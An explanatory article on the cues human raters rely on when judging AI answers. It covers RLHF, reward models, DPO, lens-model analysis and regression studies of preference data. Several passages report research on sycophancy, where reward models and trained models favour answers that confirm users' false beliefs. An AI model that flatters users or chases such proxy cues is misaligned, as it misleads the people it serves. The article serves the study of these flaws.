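# Which Cues Human Raters Use When Judging AI Outputs

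## How are human ratings collected, and how do they train models?

Human raters score the outputs of AI systems or choose between them. AI companies use these judgments to compare and train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a statistical model to the ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly on that model. Raters often cannot check whether an answer is correct or safe, but they can see its length, its layout, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. Researchers study how much these visible features determine the ratings.

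A rater might compare two answers to the question of which vitamin deficiency causes pellagra. Answer A runs to four paragraphs under headings. It correctly describes the rash, diarrhoea and dementia, adds some history, and states firmly that the cause is a lack of thiamine, vitamin B1. Answer B correctly says, in one line, that the cause is a lack of niacin, vitamin B3. The rater has a few minutes, no medical training and no answer key, and A looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. A quick search would settle this case, but it wouldn't show whether a long proof or a piece of tax advice is sound.

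A's headings and firm tone are *cues*, features of an output that a rater can observe. Correctness is the *criterion*, what the rating should measure, and is established independently of the rater. Cues do not always track the criterion, and the lens model, a method from the psychology of judgment, measures how closely they do.

### Who rates, and in what form

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 edition), professional workers produce the preference data behind the most popular models. This data records which of two or more outputs raters chose. Developers usually buy it from vendors, who recruit the workers and agree on long instructions with the buyer. A small contract of around $500,000 might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones.

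The journalist Joseph Cox obtained some of OpenAI's instructions for contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how a contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. One guide defines an excellent answer as accurate, helpful, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". A single rating can therefore combine accuracy, which the contractor may be unable to check, with qualities such as warmth that anyone can see at a glance.

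Working conditions matter too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists complaints that include time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that vendors had dismissed several for using a chatbot to do the work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These accounts come from four anonymous people, so they can't show how common bad faith is, but some of the data treated as human judgment plainly does not reflect it.

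Vendors also supply specialists, and buyers have to book mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead. Ordinary users rate answers too. Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, and ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public comparison site, visitors vote between two models' answers or declare a tie. Some companies train on their users' votes, and others use them only to see which model users prefer.

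Ratings come in a few basic forms. Raters may score a single answer, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, they pick which of two answers they prefer and sometimes record how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, but training used only which answer the rater preferred. Raters may also give a yes/no label for whether an answer contains an error or is harmful.

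Developers mostly train models on raters' choices between two answers. People find it hard to score a poem about roses in the style of Shakespeare, and much easier to pick the better of two. But a choice gives less information than a score. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Raters' judgments also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected 1–7 scores for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, then checked whether people chose the answer with the higher score. Across 500 human comparisons, the scores and choices disagreed 58% of the time. That figure overstates the conflict somewhat, because it counts a pair with equal scores as a disagreement whenever the rater chose one, and human raters gave a large share of answers the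 full 7. The figure is less informative than the team's reading of individual cases, in which raters could give a denser answer the higher score but prefer the more accurate one when they saw the two together. If that pattern is general, the format of a rating task affects which cues raters rely on.

### From ratings to a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on good example answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. The developers then fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, which predicts how highly a rater would score an output, and use it to train the language model further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that companies usually repeat this process, updating the preference data, the reward model and the safety policies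 as they go.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the long pellagra answer, which blames the wrong vitamin, a score of 1.5 and the short one 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 raters will choose the long answer. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means that 95 in 100 will choose the higher-scoring answer. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference between scores for the same prompt matters.

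Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each choice the developer computes a loss,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the reward model to bring the average down. With the scores above, a rater who picks A contributes a loss of 0.31 and a rater who picks B contributes 1.31. Votes for A widen the gap and votes for B narrow it. If 73% of raters pick A, the two pressures balance at a gap of about 1. Nothing in this calculation refers to niacin. Correctness enters only so far as it moved the raters.

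Training a reward model on scores requires a different loss from training one on choices. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the scores from 1–7 to 0–1 and minimised the squared difference between the model's output and the rescaled score. When they trained a reward model on choices instead, they had to discard the ties because the loss for choices can't use them.

The fitted reward model can then score answers that no person has read, using whatever properties of the text correlated with raters' choices in the data. If raters chose answers with headings more often, for example, headings can raise the score.

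### Three ways to use the ratings

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

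Bansal and colleagues used best-of-N to select answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. They compared two reward models, one trained on scores and the other on choices between answers. The AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of rating. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model, and which reward model did better depended on how the judges gave their ratings. When judges chose between answers, the choice-based reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one raised it by 5.3. When judges gave scores, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

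Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, towards kinds of text that no rater ever saw and for which the reward model's scores are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training maximises

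average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to answers the old one rarely gave. β sets the optimisation pressure. At small values the penalty dominates and keeps the policy near its starting point, but the reward takes over as β increases.

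This objective has an exact solution, though practical algorithms only approximate it. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the policy could give only the two pellagra answers and began by giving each half the time. If the wrong answer's score were higher by 1, the policy would give it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. At the higher β, the model would almost always give an answer that only a majority of raters preferred.

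*Direct preference optimisation*, a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It inverts the formula that gives the best policy for a set of rewards, so that rewards can be calculated from the policy. An answer's reward equals (1/β) × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels, and the developer can compute the rest directly from the policy's probabilities. Training then adjusts the policy so that chosen answers gain probability relative to rejected ones. At β = 1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one implies an 80% preference for the chosen one. The method still trains on the same choices, so a rater who was fooled by the thiamine answer distorts the training just as before.

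### Human ratings in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, human judgment was the only workable source of this kind of feedback. Developers still use human ratings, but in mathematics and much of programming, a program can now check the answer and assign the reward without a rater. For open-ended tasks, where answers can't be checked this way, developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that score or compare answers in place of people. Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of requirements for the particular task. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

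AI developers still use human ratings. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the materials for the later training of its Gemini models, and OpenAI's contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers in September. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

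The preference labels used to train an AI judge can come from people or from another model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge built for research on answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the candidate answers, and a third labelled 98,327 pairs of them. The developers had not validated the judge against the preferences of human speakers, so its good results show agreement with another model's labels, and speakers of those languages might choose different answers.

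### Agreement and accuracy

Whether a rating can be wrong depends on what it is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may act as a representative sample of the public, with some authority to decide how a system behaves. A rater who disagrees with the majority about which of two poems is nicer has made no mistake, but even a majority of raters can be wrong about what causes pellagra.

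According to Coyne, companies commonly check ratings either by comparing them with "gold" labels that the designers wrote or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. Measuring agreement is easier because it needs no answer key, but it doesn't show how often raters are right. Bansal and colleagues, for example, treated the majority view of three raters as the ground truth and found that a fourth matched it 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie.

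A rater who always picks the longer answer, even when it is worse, would give the same verdicts again next month, and a hundred such raters would agree on every pair.

The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 25 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if a misleading cue lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further. Averaging removes the errors that differ from rater to rater but not the ones they share.

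Such shared errors do occur. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between answers that corrected a user's false belief and well-written answers that confirmed it. Both people and reward models trained partly on human choices tended to prefer the true answers, but not reliably. The researchers could detect these errors only because they already knew which answers were true.

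## How does the lens model separate raters' cues from the truth?

An answer key lets researchers count raters' mistakes. To explain the mistakes, they also need to know which features of the answers swayed the raters and whether those features were related to correctness, and the lens model measures both.

The lens model began in the study of vision. A person judging how far away a tree stands perceives only signs of the distance, such as the size of the tree's image on the retina. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, compared such signs to a lens through which people view an object. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes how Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot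 test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

Diagrams of the model show the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in between. A line from each cue to the criterion represents the cue's validity, and a line from the cue to the judgment represents the weight the judge gives it. Brunswik called the cue's validity "ecological validity". Many psychologists now misuse that term to mean the realism of an experiment, as John Kihlstrom explains in a newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2020).

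When people rate AI answers, the judgment is the rating. A rater can go wrong by relying on a cue with little validity or by giving too little weight to a valid one. A cue's validity depends on the set of answers. Citations might be a good sign of accuracy in one model's answers but worthless when another model invents its sources.

### The lens equation

A lens analysis needs a set of answers. For each one, the analyst measures the cues, establishes the criterion independently of the rater, and records the rater's score. The analyst then fits two linear regressions on the same cues. One finds the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the criterion, and the other finds the weighted sum that best predicts the rater's scores. Achievement, the correlation between the scores and the criterion, then breaks down as follows:

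achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

*Re* (the e stands for "environment") is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction from the cues. If the visible cues predict correctness only weakly, *Re* is low, and even an ideal rater with no other information would often be wrong.

*Rs* (s for "subject") is the correlation between the rater's actual scores and the scores predicted from the cues. It would be 1 for a rater who applied the same weights to every answer. It falls when a tired or careless rater gives different scores to answers with identical cues, or when the rater responds to something the analyst has not measured.

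The matching index, *G*, is the correlation between the two predictions. It is 1 when the rater's weights are proportional to the ideal ones, even if they are all half the size. It is negative when the rater mostly mistakes good signs for bad ones.

*C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. Suppose a rater notices a false step in a proof and marks the proof down, but the analyst has measured only length and tone. Length and tone predict neither the low score nor the proof's failure, yet the two occur together. Enough cases like this make *C* positive. A rater who rightly distrusts both very short and very long answers also makes *C* positive, because a straight-line regression can't represent that pattern.

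The equation holds for any set of data, however the rater makes judgments, because each regression splits its target into a prediction and a remainder uncorrelated with any of the cues. The prediction on one side therefore can't correlate with the remainder on the other, which leaves only the two products in the equation.

### A rater who trusts a confident tone

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that answers differ in two cues, how much checkable evidence they give and how confident they sound. The cues do not correlate with each other, and the analyst has standardised both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Evidence has a validity of 0.5 and tone a validity of 0.1. The rater gives evidence a weight of 0.3 and tone a weight of 0.6. Then:

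Re = √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51

Rs = √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67

G = (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.51 × 0.67) = 0.61

With C = 0, achievement is 0.61 × 0.51 × 0.67 = 0.21. An equally consistent rater who weighted evidence and tone in the ideal ratio of five to one would have a G of 1 and an achievement of 0.34. This correlation is still modest because the cues predict correctness only weakly and the rater applies them inconsistently.

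If the first rater kept the same lopsided weights but applied them with perfect consistency, Rs would rise to 1 and achievement to 0.31. Averaging has a similar effect. If five raters shared these weights and their other variation was independent, their mean score would reach an achievement of 0.28, and adding more such raters could not raise it above 0.31. Reaching the ceiling of 0.51 also requires better weights. A reward model fitted to the ratings would smooth out the raters' noise in the same way but reproduce their preference for confident wording.

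C can matter as much as the weights. If C were 0.2 for the original rater, perhaps because the rater sometimes spots real errors, achievement would rise from 0.21 to 0.34. An analyst who looked only at the weight on tone would underestimate the rater's achievement.

### How well people usually judge

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens studies, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55. G averaged 0.81, Rs 0.80, Re 0.79 and C 0.05. These figures come from the working paper. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly.

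People in these studies weighted cues quite well. The median G was 0.91, higher than the mean, so a minority of badly matched cases pulled the mean down. Inconsistency also lowered achievement. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that mean achievement would have been 0.64 if a formula had applied each judge's own weights consistently.

Raters of AI answers may do worse because their task is harder than the ones most of these judges faced. About four in five of the environments were laboratory tasks, and most of those had only two or three cues. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. An AI answer has dozens of features that might sway a rater, and nobody lists them in advance.

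After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts weighted cues more consistently than novices, but their weights were no closer to how the cues actually related to the criterion. Feedback helped when it described that relationship. They found no evidence that people improved from learning the outcome of each judgment, so a rater who hears only "right" or "wrong" after each answer may not learn which cues to distrust.

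Some of these averages are probably too low. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews failed to correct for measurement error or for studies that reduced a graded quantity to two categories. Both problems usually lower correlations. AI ratings often have just two categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect", so a low achievement figure may partly result from the rating format.

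### Which cues do people use to spot AI text?

One study measured both sides of the lens for people reading AI-written text, though it did not calculate the lens model equation. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed people short personal profiles of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. People had written half of the profiles, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, two early language models, had written the rest. In three main experiments with 4,000 participants, people identified the source 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

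However, the participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they were not guessing at random. The researchers therefore fitted two regressions on the same 15 features, one predicting whether a participant would suspect that a profile was AI-written and the other predicting whether it was. In the table, a figure above 1 means the feature raised the odds of AI authorship, and a figure below 1 means it lowered them.

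| Cue | Odds ratio for "people suspected AI" | Odds ratio for "AI wrote it" |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no reliable link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |

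People rightly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. But they also suspected AI when they saw long words, rare word pairs and grammatical problems, all of which were more common in human profiles. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, though these didn't help distinguish human profiles from AI ones. A simple rule based on the two valid cues was right 58.8% of the time. It flagged a profile as AI-generated if at least a third of a separate group of readers had called it nonsensical or repetitive.

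Half the participants in the dating experiment could earn a bonus for accuracy, and half of those in the freelancer experiment learned after each profile whether they had been right. Neither group did better than the other participants in its experiment. The feedback result fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding about outcome feedback.

To exploit the readers' cues, the researchers then generated many new AI profiles, used classifiers trained on participants' judgments to predict how human each would seem, and sampled from the top fifth. New participants judged these profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. This is much like best-of-N selection, with a predictor of human judgment as the reward model.

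These cues come from GPT-2 and GPT-3 text and may not carry over to newer models. Readers can also be much better at telling human from AI writing on other texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports a separate experiment on short German chat messages, some written by students and the rest by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. If one human and one AI message were picked at random, readers' ratings would put them in the right order about 82% of the time.

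### What if the judge is a language model?

Laubrock applied the full lens equation to language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written those same messages. The models were small and open-weight, so anyone can inspect their internal workings. Laubrock compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which was further trained to act as an assistant.

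The cues were 34 properties of the text, such as word length, sentence length and the share of nouns. Together they predicted authorship moderately well, with an Re of 0.56. This fell to 0.40 when Laubrock tested the regression on messages it had not been fitted to. Such a drop is common when an analyst fits many cues to few texts, here 300 messages.

G was negative for most of the post-trained models, including Gemma 3 4B (−0.49), Gemma 3 12B (−0.58) and Qwen3 8B (−0.61) on held-out messages. These models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, although the human messages in this collection contained more adjectives, proper nouns and long words. OLMo 2 had a G of +0.37 after the first stage of its post-training. The analysis used the models' relative probabilities for the two possible answers because many of the models gave almost every text the same answer.

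Laubrock also split the judge's side of the lens into two steps: *encoding*, in which the model turns the text into an internal representation, and *readout*, in which it turns that representation into an answer. To test the encoding, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict authorship from the model's internal activity. The probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, so information about authorship was present even when the models' answers pointed in the wrong direction. Probes can't prove that a model uses this information, so Laubrock relied on further experiments, such as swapping internal states between versions of a model, to show that post-training had changed the readout.

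A second lens analysis used 1,600 hotel reviews, half by real guests and half by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Here post-training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3 8B. Every post-trained model in the analysis treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this cue had a validity of only 0.03, and ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue.

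Training on correct labels did not always help either. Laubrock gave the OLMo 2 base model about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles, mixed with ordinary training data. Its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but it then ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. The signs that distinguished AI news from human news pointed in the opposite direction in chats. Human raters could make the same mistake if they learned cues from one kind of answer and then judged another.

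In human raters, encoding and readout correspond to noticing a cue and using it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests this distinction in language models without examining their internals. Across 500 scenarios, it measures whether a model can identify a cue when asked directly and how much the cue changes the model's judgment. Models sometimes identified a cue that had little effect on their judgment. Researchers could test raters in the same way to distinguish those who don't notice that a source is missing from those who notice but don't care, since the two groups need different help.

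### Preference and safety ratings

Jakesch et al. and Laubrock studied judgments about who wrote a text or whether a review was genuine. Laubrock also tested judgments of true and false statements, but with probes rather than the lens equation. Neither study asked people which of two AI answers they preferred or whether an answer was safe.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full lens analysis of human preference or safety ratings, though the closest work covers parts of one. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to compare how organisations and language models weight the same cues. This shows whether two judges agree, but both could be making the same mistake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that models used as proxies for human preferences relied too heavily on length, structure and style, and investigated how biases in the training data contribute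 to this.

The main obstacle to a lens analysis is getting the data, which must include many judgments from each rater and a separate check of whether each answer is correct or safe. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, each person made 88 judgments on average, and the criterion was always known. Preference data usually comes without a criterion, so regressions on it can estimate the raters' weights but not the cues' validities or G.

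When raters choose between two answers, the analyst can use differences in the answers' cues, such as word count, to predict which answer the rater chose and, separately, which was more accurate. Both outcomes are binary, so the usual method is logistic regression. The cue weights from the two models can still be compared, but the lens equation no longer holds exactly because it depends on ordinary linear regression.

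### When cues come together

Long answers tend to have more headings, and when two cues rise and fall together, regression can't easily separate their effects on the rater's scores. Suppose that length and headings correlate at 0.9, and that a rater's scores correlate at 0.50 with length and 0.45 with headings. The regression then gives length a weight of 0.5 and headings a weight of 0. If the two correlations with the scores are swapped in a second batch of answers, the weights swap too. With about fifty answers in each batch, chance alone could easily produce that change, but an analyst might conclude that the rater had switched from one cue to the other.

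The predicted scores hardly change, however. Both regressions fit equally well, and their predictions correlate at 0.9, so G is usually steadier than the individual weights. When cues overlap this much, it is safer to say that the rater favours long, structured answers than to say how much of that preference is due to length and how much to structure.

Cues that the analyst leaves out cause a related problem. A rater who cares only about evidence will seem to favour length if well-supported answers are longer and the analyst has measured only length.

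An experiment can separate the cues, for instance by showing raters the same answer with and without headings. But Brunswik thought experiments should preserve the patterns in which cues occur together where people learn to judge. A 900-word answer without paragraph breaks helps isolate the effect of layout, but raters seldom see one, so their reaction to it may be weak evidence of how they usually judge. Among the studies Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, the cues were uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory studies and in none of the field studies.

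People may also switch cues between answers, relying on citations in one and on tone in the next. Brunswik considered this substitution central to how people judge. A regression that gives each cue one fixed weight averages over these switches.

Correlated cues can mislead the rater as well as the analyst. In the Brunswik Society newsletter, Stephen Broomell proposes that people grow confident when cues agree, even if the cues are all poor guides. A rater might take the headings, detail and firm tone of the long pellagra answer as three independent signs of expertise, but one fluent model produced all three, and it would have produced them just as readily in an answer that named the right vitamin.

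### Mistake or taste?

A weight can only be a mistake relative to some criterion. Suppose the second cue in the worked example is clear layout instead of confident tone, with the same validity for correctness (0.1) and the same weight from the rater (0.6), so G is still 0.61. If the criterion is instead how well a reader understands the answer, and evidence has a validity of 0.3 for this and layout 0.5, G rises to almost 1. The rater looks badly biased under the first criterion and nearly ideal under the second, although the ratings are the same.

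Features that don't indicate whether an answer is true can still help a reader. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had people evaluate language-model answers that varied in length and correctness. Participants were more accurate with medium-length answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. A rater who prefers a medium-length answer to a very short one may therefore be choosing something useful, even if length doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

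Many rating tasks combine several criteria, such as accuracy and warmth in OpenAI's guide. Raters who give weight to warmth are then partly doing what the developer asked. Whether they give it too much weight depends on how much accuracy the developer would give up for warmth, which no analysis of the ratings can determine.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens equation penalises errors equally in both directions, which may not suit every task. In a safety rating, approving instructions for making a poison is worse than rejecting a harmless recipe. Two raters with the same achievement could differ greatly in how often they make the more dangerous error.

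One way to tell a mistake from a taste is to ask whether the rater would keep the preference after learning the facts. A rater who knows that two answers both name the right vitamin, and still prefers the one with headings, has a taste that a developer may reasonably serve. A rater who picked the thiamine answer because its headings looked expert would presumably switch after learning it was wrong.

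## What do regressions on preference data reveal about raters' weights?

Developers can rarely ask raters whether they would keep a preference after learning the facts, but they can use preference data to estimate how much weight raters gave each cue. First, someone has to decide which cues to measure.

### From choices to weights

Suppose that pairs of answers differ in two cues, headings and firm tone. The analyst codes each pair from A's side: +1 if A has more of a cue, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. For something countable, such as words, the analyst can subtract B's count from A's instead. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

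P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁ × difference in cue 1 + w₂ × difference in cue 2 + …)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of named cues in place of the reward model's score.

In an invented example, if raters choose the answer with headings 60% of the time when nothing else differs, headings have a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they choose the answer with the firmer tone 55% of the time when nothing else differs, firmness has a weight of 0.20. When answer A has both the headings and the firmer tone, the weights add up to 0.61, and raters should choose A 65% of the time. When A has the headings but B is firmer, they should choose A 55% of the time. Real pairs seldom differ in just one cue, so the regression estimates all the weights together.

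Researchers usually convert the weights into percentages, in one of two ways that are easy to confuse. If an answer with headings beats one without them 60% of the time, headings are worth 10 points measured from an even split (60% minus 50%), or 20 points measured as the difference between the two answers' win rates (60% minus 40%).

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, analyzed scores instead of choices. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models of the time and the rest by people. The researchers then regressed the scores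 on the errors, so each weight estimates how many points that kind of error took off the score.

Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting something in the request, counted against a response much less. This fits the worry that raters neglect what they can't easily check, but part of the gap is reasonable, because a news summary with one wrong date may still be useful, while a refusal to summarise the story gives the reader nothing.

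Measurement may explain some of the rest. A "factual error" in this regression is one that other crowdworkers reported, and they agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Noise of this kind usually shrinks the estimated weight. The regression also leaves out errors that the crowdworkers missed, and in a second experiment they missed more errors when a text sounded assertive.

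Four of the ten errors, including harmful content and bad grammar, got a weight of zero, but each of the four occurred in less than 1% of the texts. Hosking and colleagues used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets weak ones to exactly zero. In the usual version of the Lasso, with the penalty they chose, an error that occurs in 1% of texts and is unrelated to the other errors gets a weight of zero unless it lowers the rating by more than about one point on the five-point scale. Raters could therefore dislike harmful content or bad grammar quite strongly without the regression detecting it.

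Raters also saw pairs of outputs from the same model in which one text, a "distractor", answered a different prompt. They gave the distractor the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though a summary of the wrong article can be accurate and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

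The raters may have been checking facts against the article in front of them, which would make a summary of another story look invented. But this can't explain why they also marked the mismatched texts as contradicting themselves more often, since whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole text, which then influences their answers to the specific questions. If so, that impression may account for part of the correlation between reported errors and overall scores. Factual errors would then look more important to the score than they are, which makes their low weight more striking.

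### Twenty-three cues coded by GPT-4

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic released in 2022. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, use of references and agreement with the user's beliefs. GPT-4 could also rate the two answers equal on a feature. The team then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, with a prior that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

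The regression, which used a short list of readable cues, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it had not been fitted to. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Because the test used 1,000 pairs, chance alone could shift the regression's score by nearly three points either way, so the two did equally well.

No single cue had much effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, a 12-point lead in win rate over the other answer. But if five cues of that strength all favoured the same answer, it would win 77% of the time.

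Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. GPT-4 coded matches with stated and implied beliefs as separate cues, but the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects, so Sharma and colleagues report them combined. Combining them gives belief-matching some advantage in a ranking against single cues, but it stayed near the top when the team left out a sixth of the data or one of the other cues. In some of these checks, an authoritative tone predicted choices better.

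Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer, so they were not simply rewarding flattery. But GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and nobody checked the facts independently. The team reviewed the labels by hand, found that GPT-4 did the task well, and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labeling.

GPT-4 could still make the mistake that Hosking's raters seem to have made, and let its general impression of the answers decide how it judges specific features. This is easy to do for several of the 23 features, because asking which answer is more relevant, more informative or better written is close to asking which is better. Some of the regression's accuracy may therefore come from GPT-4 guessing the raters' overall verdict.

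### Finding cues without a list

Both studies could estimate weights only for cues that someone had thought to include. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used an algorithm to find the cues in seven public datasets.

An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the team subtracts answer B's numbers from answer A's. The differences help to predict which answer won, but people can't interpret them directly. To make them interpretable, the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild the differences from a much shorter list of features. Each dataset has 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to capture one recognisable contrast, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other.

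To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes the contrast in a phrase. A smaller model then applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if these labels correlate reliably with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the raters' choices, holding the difference in word count fixed. Because it controls only for length, a preference for headings can absorb part of a preference for bullet points. The resulting win-rate differences therefore separate the cues less well than weights from a regression that includes every cue at once. The overlap doesn't seem severe, since 47 of the 50 cues still predicted choices when the team put the ten strongest for each of five datasets into a joint regression.

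To see how much the cues explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They used AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen pair that response A won higher than one that response A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the cues reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the cues captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

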